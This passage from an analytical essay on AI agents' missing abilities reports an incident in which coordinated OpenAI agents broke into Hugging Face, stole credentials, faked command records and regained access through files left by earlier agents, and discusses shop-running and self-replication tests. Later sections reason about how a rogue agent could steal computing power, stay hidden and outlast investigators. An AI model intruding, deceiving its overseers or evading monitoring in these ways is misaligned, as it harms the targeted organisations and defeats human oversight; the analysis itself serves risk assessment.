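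Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents' projects lasted "multiple agent 'lifetimes'". METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is a judgement, since nobody reran the test without the board, and METR admits that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped. A lone agent might still have broken into Hugging Face, since one agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way to get at confidential files, although it was looking for credentials because others had asked for them.

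The agents built this shared memory themselves, using a service meant for installing software. An assessment that covers only a model and the scaffold its developer gave it can therefore miss a substitute for memory that the agents create. The risk is greatest where many agents can write to the same place.

### Unknown flaws and familiar ideas

OpenAI reports that the agents found and used several previously unknown flaws in the package-store software. No training data could have contained these flaws, so the agents had to discover them.

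Much of the rest of the attack recombined existing methods and tools. The agents used passwords that people had left exposed, adapted a published attack, and connected public web services in ways their makers hadn't expected. They also had to work out how Hugging Face's systems fitted together, which resembles discovering the hidden rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Neither report describes any of the flaws as a new kind. The agents probably applied familiar ideas about how software fails to programs where nobody had noticed those failures, though the reports don't say so directly.

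The agents' ways of organising themselves were similar. When the main board became too crowded, two agents set up personal mailboxes, apparently without knowing of each other. Nobody used the first, but the second caught on. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. Mailboxes and digital signatures are old inventions that the models would have known from training. The agents had to recognise that they needed them, but didn't have to invent a new concept, as Cayley did with matrices.

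The attack required novel reasoning in the sense of finding hidden rules and unknown flaws, and the agents could do both. It gives no evidence that they could invent a new concept, but the attack didn't require that.

### Test conditions and limited damage

The first reason for scepticism is how the test was set up. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, turned off its filters and given some of them far more computing time than customers can get. Several hundred of the test's tasks may have been impossible; METR cites an estimate of 30–40% from the test's developers. The package store didn't keep its users separate, and Hugging Face credentials were available on the public internet. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that agents are over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

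If that result holds up, the risk to people who use OpenAI's public products is much lower than the attack suggests, though OpenAI ran the experiments itself and METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards. But these objections concern the models' opportunity and tendency to misbehave, not their abilities, which don't increase when a filter is switched off.

The damage was also limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and the changes the agents tried to make to some of Hugging Face's private code never reached its live systems. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested in July that the models might not have seen their actions as cheating. The transcripts METR read in August support Carreira's point, but they make Fortune's suggestion hard to believe for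 many of the agents.

One agent had credentials that would have let it restart or delete some of Hugging Face's servers, but it decided not to do either because of the ethical risk. It kept using other stolen credentials. Another agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third objected. In cases like these, the agents' restraint, rather than a lack of ability, limited the harm. Someone who wanted to do damage could try to train that restraint away or instruct a model to ignore it.

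The claim that the agents kept no lasting foothold is correct for Hugging Face, as far as anyone has reported. It is less convincing for OpenAI's systems, where agents regained access on 19 July using files that other agents had left behind. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It later removed the package store from this part of its research systems.

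METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, although METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that this may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive, or their deception more innocent, than it was. Agents had also learned to fake the record of which command they had run. At least 96 transcripts contain these fakes, although all the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. The message counts and the outline of the attack are therefore more reliable than any detailed account of the agents' motives.

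### Other incidents and a simulated attack

Agents other than OpenAI's also acted without permission in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of them. In Australia, an agent took an unauthorised action involving the Medicare portal.

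According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described an incident involving the Institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. METR reports that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. These cases make it harder to blame the behaviour on one unusual research model, but they provide little evidence about continual learning, because a short breach doesn't show whether an agent could improve over months.

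The Institute also measures the ability under controlled conditions. In one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

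This result shows that an agent can carry out a long attack without hundreds of others to help. If the steps were independent and the agent had one chance at each, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate per step of

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963.$$

An agent can often retry a failed step, so it may not need to be that reliable. An attacker can also repeat the whole operation, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about 83%.

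But the range has no active defenders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Hugging Face had people who could respond, although they didn't lock the agents out until the 13th. The simulation is therefore a cleaner measure of technical skill, while the real attack is better evidence of what happens when a target defends itself.

### Which version of the argument fails

The Hugging Face attack refutes the broadest version of the argument, which holds that AI agents can't do serious unauthorised harm until they have all three missing abilities. The agents spent a weekend inside another company's systems with no person directing each step. The board substituted well enough for lasting memory, and there were so many agents that a few could fail without stopping the rest. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched ever found the board, but they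 were enough to carry out the attack. The lack of continual learning in the weights was at most a secondary obstacle to this kind of operation.

The attack doesn't refute the narrower claim that agents can't operate independently for months against people who are trying to stop them. These agents didn't have to pay for their own computing power, and they faced little organised resistance until the end. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, one of the remaining agents noticed and told the others. Another assumed the errors meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The best coordinators had already stopped by then, so this was a poor test of how the group would have adapted. It is the attack's only evidence on that point, though, and the agents' response was unimpressive.

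Cotra expects that narrower version to become harder to defend soon. At the end of August she predicted that leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months. She argues that the July agents put their effort into fooling an automated scorer and could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. Her prediction is a personal extrapolation from one very unusual event. If it comes true, then judging by the files of 19 July, such a presence might last without any new learning algorithm, because each generation of agents could use what the previous one left.

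## Agents left to run for weeks in shops and self-replication tests

The attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend. No one has published a test of whether an agent could support itself for months while people try to stop it, and such a test would be dangerous if the agent succeeded. The nearest evidence comes from agents that run small shops and must earn money, track stock and deal with customers who try to cheat them. Researchers have also tested some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself to new computers.

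### A simulated vending machine

Most of the shop trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave language models \$500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of \$2. The agent had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and tell a second agent to stock the machine. It saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save unlimited notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

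Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of \$2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with \$844. The model sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best run it noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person had missed.

Many runs failed because of the same small mistake. After receiving an email with a delivery date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date and told the second agent to stock them. When this failed, the first agent only had to wait a few hours for the goods. In its worst run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed and reported the continuing \$2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice.

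Backlund and Petersson argue that memory limits don't explain these breakdowns. They found almost no correlation (0.167) between the day an agent's 30,000 tokens filled up and the day its sales stopped. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory. This is good evidence that long inputs weren't the cause, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after their memory had filled up and they had started to lose their oldest messages.

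The transcripts are better evidence. When an agent misjudged a delivery, the email it was dealing with was usually only a few days old and should still have been in its context window. Sonnet also wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never reread them, so more storage wouldn't have helped.

### Higher balances in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, so its results aren't comparable with those of the first version.

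| Model | Average final balance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | \$3,591 | TechRadar, early 2026 |
| Gemini 3 | \$5,478 | TechRadar, early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | \$8,017 | TechRadar, early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | Andon Labs, September 2026 |

The three earlier figures come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Progress wasn't steady, as Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about \$63,000, four times Astra's result. That figure doesn't come from a person's actual run.

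Some newer models make money in ways a shop's owner might not want. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a version of the test in which several agents compete. Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its competitors. It paid \$8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring customers carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid \$655 in refunds and still won, so an agent didn't need to cheat customers to succeed. But an agent already operating illegally would have little reason not to cheat them.

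The higher balances don't show that agents learn more during the year, because a newer model may start with a better strategy. *AutoVend* (2026), a later shop benchmark, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. To measure learning, a tester would have to change the market halfway through the year and see whether an agent with six months of notes adapts better than a fresh copy of the same model.

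### Real shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The trial, called Project Vend, lasted a month, according to the journalist Noor Al-Sibai. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, save notes, set prices and chat with customers, while people stocked the fridge.

Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of \$100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost \$15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff also talked it into discounts and got it to sell tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

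Other shops did no better that summer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by agents based on six models. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer \$50,000 of store credit for \$1,000 and then let him pay the \$1,000 out of the credit.

Anthropic then moved Claudius to newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a customer database, a list of what each item had cost, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. By December, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had machines in three cities and rarely had a week at a loss.

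The agent was still easy to fool. It was about to sign a contract to supply onions at a fixed future price until someone mentioned that a 1958 law bans such contracts. During a vote on what to call a new AI manager, it announced that a colleague had been elected chief executive after an employee made an unsupported claim about the votes. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a similar shop with \$1,000, its agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

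Claudius's shop improved with experience, but Anthropic's staff did much of the learning. They saw that Claudius quoted prices without checking them, wrote a procedure to stop this, and added it to the instructions. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. An agent operating alone would have to notice its own bad habits and write its own procedures.

Andon Labs' most ambitious shop opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its manager, an agent called Luna that runs on Claude models, got \$100,000, a company credit card and human employees, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes. After five months a little over \$60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about \$20,000, and the fees for using Claude came to about the same. (Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3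 Employees and \$100,000* says that the shop was "down \$62,000" after four months, which may confuse the money left with the money lost.)

A human manager might have lost money too, since five months' rent on the shop comes to \$37,500. But Luna also made strange decisions, such as pricing a \$25 book at \$48 and approving every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Willison (2026) reports that another agent, at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode.

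### What the agents forgot and what they misjudged

A failure is one of memory if the agent once had the information it needed but lost it or didn't look it up, and one of judgement if the agent had the information in front of it and still acted badly.

| Failure | Information the agent needed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stocking goods that hadn't arrived | In a recent email | Judgement |
| Selling \$50,000 of credit for \$1,000 | In the same conversation | Judgement |
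| Pricing a \$25 book at \$48 | Easy to look up | Judgement |
| Ignoring an employee's repeated lateness | In Luna's saved policy | Memory, perhaps judgement too |
| Bringing back discount codes | Discussed days before | Unclear |

The lateness case shows that notes can fail even when nothing has been deleted. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten an attendance policy it wrote itself. After Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, Luna recommended dismissal. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports Petersson's explanation that agents often fail to act unless prompted. A scaffold could fix part of this problem by making the agent review its policies every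 Monday.

The discount codes are a harder case. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to please customers. If so, Claudius's weights made it likely to give discounts, and its decision to stop could affect its behaviour only while that decision was in the context window. A person who has been cheated a few times becomes warier without rereading a note about it. This is a good argument for learning in the weights, but not a decisive one, because stronger instructions later reduced the discounts.

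Most of the expensive mistakes were failures of judgement, and newer models have made fewer of them in simulation. Models have improved less in the real shops, partly because customers there keep inventing new tricks.

### Tests of self-replication

An agent replicates itself if it copies its weights and software to another computer and keeps running there. In 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which splits this into obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The models they tested could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights that had only simple protection. The models struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

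The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model needs a success rate per attempt of only

$$1-0.5^{1/10}\approx 6.7\%$$

to reach that mark, if its attempts are independent. For an agent that can try again without anyone noticing, though, 7% may be enough.

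The Institute reported in December 2025 that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that the tests were controlled and simplified, and that success in them doesn't show that a model could replicate itself in real conditions. An agent with one try at each of the four stages and a 60% chance at each would complete the whole process about 13% of the time ($0.6^4$), not 60%. But the figure is for the models of 2025, and those of late 2026 would probably do better.

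Continual learning would matter most at the stage where the agent has to stay on the new machine. A test that takes hours can show whether a copy restarts after a crash, but not how the agent would cope in its third month, after its host had changed the security rules twice.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, in terms of how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

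$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. In May 2026 METR estimated this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR can't say how much more, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need many tasks shorter and longer than that. If a test had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the measured success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and the estimate of $h$ would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Better tests would need many more long tasks, and METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days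 on each or estimate how long those people would take.

The 16 hours also don't measure how long Mythos can keep running. A model may need only an hour for a job that takes a person two days, and a simple agent can run for weeks if each of its tasks is short, as in running a vending machine.

Even a time horizon of a thousand hours on METR's tasks wouldn't show that a model can learn from months of work in one setting. The tasks are self-contained, so a model starts each one with everything it needs and carries nothing over to the next. It can do well on them without learning what a particular customer likes or how a rival reacts to being undercut. The time horizon is better evidence about whether an agent could carry out a long break-in, which it can treat as one large task, than about whether it could run a shop or hide from investigators.

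### What months of independence would require

To last for months without help, an agent would need money or a way to do without it, computing power, a way to stay hidden, and the ability to adapt when people act against it.

Honest work would barely pay for an agent's computing power today. An agent that needs a server with eight graphics processors at \$2 an hour each would spend \$384 a day. Astra's balance after a simulated year would cover about 40 days of that. Luna's fees for using Claude were as high as its sales revenue, even before rent and wages. Making more copies of an agent that loses money only multiplies the losses. A newer model might do much better, judging by how quickly the vending scores rose in 2026. Fraud or theft might also pay better than honest work, and Anthropic warned in its first report that criminals could use money-making agents to finance their activities.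 None of this seems to need learning in the weights, because notes are well suited to bookkeeping and an agent can write down a fraud that works and repeat it.

An agent could also steal computing power instead of renting it. The Hugging Face attackers used most of the skills this takes, and an agent can keep much of what it learns about a host by saving programs and passwords. Access to the weights is a bigger obstacle. If an agent uses its model through a company's servers, the company can cut it off. An agent based on an open model doesn't have this problem, since anyone can download another copy, but the best models usually aren't open.

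Copies have mixed effects on concealment. Suppose investigators have a 1% chance each week of finding any given copy, independently of the others. Over 26 weeks, the chance that they find none of ten copies is

$$0.99^{260}\approx 7\%.$$

A single copy would have a 77% chance of staying hidden, so running more copies makes it much more likely that someone discovers the operation. But the chance that investigators find all ten copies is less than one in a million. In practice the copies wouldn't be independent, because they would share methods, passwords and probably a message board, so finding one could lead investigators to the rest.

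Keeping notes is also risky for an agent in hiding, because investigators can read them. OpenAI used credentials in its agents' files to help confirm their part in the July attack. An agent that stored what it learned in its weights would leave evidence that is harder to read. Hiding also takes judgement. Entrepreneur reported that Luna posted an employee's salary in a public chat channel, which suggests it would be bad at hiding.

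The argument that agents need continual learning is strongest when their opponents adapt. Project Vend is a mild example. Anthropic's staff spent months looking for ways to exploit Claudius and tried new tricks when the old ones stopped working. Claudius's defences improved mainly when people rewrote its instructions or replaced its model. An agent in hiding would not have that help, and its opponents would be trying harder.

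The agent could keep notes on each countermeasure and what worked against it, but these would help only if it recognised when an old lesson applied. Copies of the agent could try different responses at once and share the results, though every failed attempt would also teach the defenders something. Claudius's case suggests that copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Anthropic gave it a manager based on the same model to stop it from being too generous, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. An opponent who finds a trick that works on one copy can therefore probably use it on all of them.

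The most promising substitute for continual learning is a newer model, which might work out an opponent's new tactics on the spot, as Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. The agent running the operation could download a newer model when a developer releases open weights, then hand over its notes, much as the agents of 19 July picked up files from earlier ones. The new model might not continue the project, because its developer would have trained it separately. If it did, the operation could improve every few months without any of its models learning on the job.

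How much an agent needs to learn therefore depends on whether anyone is looking for it. An agent on a forgotten server with a working source of stolen money might last for months relying only on its notes. If a security team studies the agent and changes its defences every week, the lack of continual learning could well stop the agent, at least until new models arrive faster than the defenders can adapt.

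## Automated AI research and forecasts that use one measure of progress

New models would arrive faster if AI systems did the research behind them. The strongest argument that the missing abilities are only secondary gaps is based on this speedup. On this view, a system that can't learn on the job or learn from little data is still dangerous if it is good at AI research, because that research will produce a successor that has the missing abilities.

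### Which comes first

Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do, because developers can make up for poor sample efficiency with more practice and computation when a job is valuable enough.

AI companies also have good reasons to automate AI research first. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that these companies understand their own work best and pay their researchers very high salaries. Greenblatt added that as AI got better at research, the companies would keep more of their computing power for themselves and raise prices for everyone else. AI might therefore do most of the work at an AI company while accountants still did their own. Greenblatt put the chance that AI could largely automate such a company at 25% within four years and 50% within eight.

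He based this partly on how quickly agents were improving at software tasks. At the time, they could do tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and he expected them to reach 8 or 16 hours in just under two years. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview supports this forecast. He also expected that a system able to do week-long tasks could, with some extra work, come close to replacing a research engineer, but nobody has tested that yet.

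Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could do the most important research. His point about the biologist and her slides also applies to AI laboratories, where a researcher learns over months which measurements to trust and which ideas failed last year for reasons nobody wrote down. If research depends on this kind of learning, AI systems will have to be capable of it before they can automate research.

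Both positions are plausible because research includes very different kinds of work. Agents can practise writing and debugging experiments the same way they practise other coding. Choosing which experiments to run is harder to practise, because a large training run can take months and nobody repeats it to see whether another choice would have worked better. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said on Patel's podcast in September 2026 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*) that weak judgement and not checking their own work well enough held models back. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive".

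A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why. If AI does a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If 80% of the work is done ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster. Experiments add to the work that doesn't speed up, because they need computing time however quickly an agent writes them. Greenblatt's rough guess in 2025 was that OpenAI used half of its computing power for experiments.

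A fivefold speed-up would still matter a great deal. In the unsigned reply to Patel's December essay, AI was expected to speed up work on continual learning by about that much. The argument does not require full automation, because people could still supply the judgement. But by Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work.

The danger might also arise before any successor is built. Greenblatt worries that in a largely automated company, AI systems would write so much code that staff could no longer follow it. Systems with the wrong goals could then use some of the company's computers without anyone noticing, sabotage safety research, or train the next model to be loyal to them. Such an agent wouldn't have to pay for its server or hide from a hostile security team for months, because its developer would supply the computing power and believe the work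 was legitimate.

### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how far AI research has been automated comes from AI companies. According to Fortune, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its own software, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These self-reported figures measure code output rather than research progress. Anthropic doesn't claim that its research is progressing eight times as fast, which would fit a year's worth of progress into less than seven weeks.

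In September Anthropic published an index that comes closer to measuring the research. According to the index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so this measure is also self-reported. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. The real speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

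The share's increase is more striking than its level. An S-curve through those two points would pass 90% by February 2027, but two points can't show that the share follows an S-curve. Companies also presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, rather than an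 intern, by March 2028.

Independent evidence is scarce and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

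Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers who have already answered a question may also judge a different answer harshly. Still, the result matches Schulman's description, since the agents could build the experiments but didn't produce research that the experts accepted. It doesn't show that the missing ability was learning on the job. Patel might say that researchers develop judgement through years of failed projects, while Greenblatt could reply that a better model will have better judgement from the start. One test would be to give an agent the reviewers' criticisms, let it save notes, and see whether its tenth project is better than its first.

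### A forecast in a share prospectus

On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned public share sale to warn that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

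Anthropic had not observed this in a current model. In its 9 November documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* explains that the policy applies when the company either observes or anticipates such an acceleration. Anthropic can therefore have met the threshold even if Claude Mythos 5.2 has not, and the claim that it has is partly a forecast about models nobody outside the company has seen.

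A prospectus is an awkward source for such a forecast. Sceptics mentioned in IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) regard it as marketing as well as disclosure. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million of the company's own shares at an estimated \$70 to \$78 each, which would raise \$56 billion to \$63 billion. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, and an investor who agrees might take the warning as good news.

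On the other hand, investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has reason to be careful with factual claims. But the fear of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list dangers that may never happen, and no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but much weaker evidence that research will go twice as fast.

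In the same part of the prospectus, according to IT之家, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a large increase in the speed of its own research in time, and that it might do so again. If a company with full access to its own records can miss an acceleration, outsiders are unlikely to spot one promptly. Anthropic also wrote that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes possible, and that it was considering a policy change to ensure this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, already provides for external review of the company's risk reports.

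The one outside estimate comes from an independent monitoring group, which found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The threshold, however, covers only acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Zvi notes, and more computing power would speed up research even if Claude contributed nothing. Separating the two causes would require comparing similar projects done with and without AI help, using the same amount of computing power.

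### Why uneven ability might slow research without stopping it

Even if AI becomes able to do AI research, its gaps might still hold it back later, when the research moves beyond what people have written about. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the gaps would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Forethought starts from a milestone it calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Even at parity, the AI systems would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the people, but they would probably still need far more data to learn anything new. Forethought guesses that, because their strengths differ, people and AI together might achieve ten times as much as the people alone.

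Poor sample efficiency then becomes a handicap. Models learn about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs written by people, not just from the original paper. When AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist. A handful of AI-written papers won't teach the next model much, because it learns so little from each example. The systems may therefore fall back below human level on the techniques they have just invented. Forethought calls this handicap the "paradigm tax". A company can overcome it, for instance by having AI generate large numbers of worked examples of the new technique, but that takes time and computing power.

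The second problem is data quality. Until now, developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate good work. Once models are better than the experts, AI will have to make better examples than any that exist. This is possible, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but Forethought expects it to be harder than copying experts. Forecasts based on past progress may therefore be too optimistic, because some of the progress credited to better algorithms may have come from better data. Forethought adds that data in some fields is already near the level of the best experts. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

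Its main argument is that these costs don't change whether progress accelerates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first big advance takes $L = 6$ months and that each later one takes $q = 0.7$ times as long as the one before. The total time for all of them is

$$L + Lq + Lq^2 + \dots = \frac{L}{1-q} = 20 \text{ months}.$$

If the missing abilities make every step take 50% longer, the steps take 9, 6.3 and 4.4 months, and so on. The total rises to 30 months, but each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the total.

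This depends on the handicap being about the same at every step. If it grew by another 50% each time, the steps in the example would take 9, 9.5 and 9.9 months, and progress would slow down. Forethought argues that the handicap should stay level because no new paradigm will have a library of human writing about it. But new ideas also build on each other, so by the third paradigm a model might need to understand two layers of concepts that no person has ever explained. Byrnes's objection to learning linear algebra in context is that unfamiliar concepts accumulate in this way. Forethought would answer that by then AI will have improved the learning methods themselves, which would remove the handicap. It is unclear whether that improvement will come before too many unfamiliar concepts accumulate.

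### What the analysis assumes

Forethought's conclusion covers the period after AI has matched human researchers. Before then, Forethought thinks data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is a lot of data on coding but little that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning doesn't generalise well, developers might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job. The analysis therefore doesn't refute Patel's objection, because it mostly applies after that objection has already failed.

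It also sets aside a shortage that has nothing to do with data. Let $R$ be all the research effort spent so far and $S$ the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computation. Suppose each doubling of $R$ produces $r$ doublings of $S$, so that $S = R^{\,r}$ in suitable units. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, the effort per month is proportional to $S$. Then

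$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R^{\,r}, \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,R^{\,r-1}.$$

As research accumulates, the growth rate of $S$ keeps rising if $r$ is above 1 and falls if $r$ is below 1. In the second case, AI research slows down even though AI is doing it.

Forethought accepts that some past discoveries worked only because companies kept training larger models. If progress would have been half as fast with constant computing power, the estimate of $r$ has to be halved. An estimate of 1.4 would become 0.7, and the acceleration would never start. Forethought says this could very plausibly block an explosion but classes it as a shortage of computing power. A forecast of whether the explosion will happen still has to include it.

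Forethought expects the accelerated research to produce systems that learn at least as efficiently as people. The possible routes include new training algorithms, better synthetic data, a search for entirely new approaches, and in-context learning with "neuralese", in which a model stores its internal activations as thoughts instead of writing everything down in words. Neuralese would remove the narrow channel of written tokens that Byrnes describes. It would also take away agents' written reasoning, which is one of the best sources of evidence about what they are doing. METR relied largely on that reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

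Forethought thinks a learning method developed on digital tasks would also work in the physical world and in ordinary workplaces, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both. Similarly, the human brain evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also do string theory. The brain example is less helpful than it looks, because brains evolved in the messy real world and then coped with abstract problems, while Forethought needs transfer in the opposite direction. Forethought's practical answer is that companies could test each new method on some real tasks and keep only the methods that transfer.

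Data on real jobs would then come quickly if people agreed to supply it. A thousand workers in one job who recorded their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although some companies will refuse to hand over their data. Employers' consent matters less for harm, because an intruder can collect experience from the systems it breaks into without anyone's permission.

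### How long until a new kind of system

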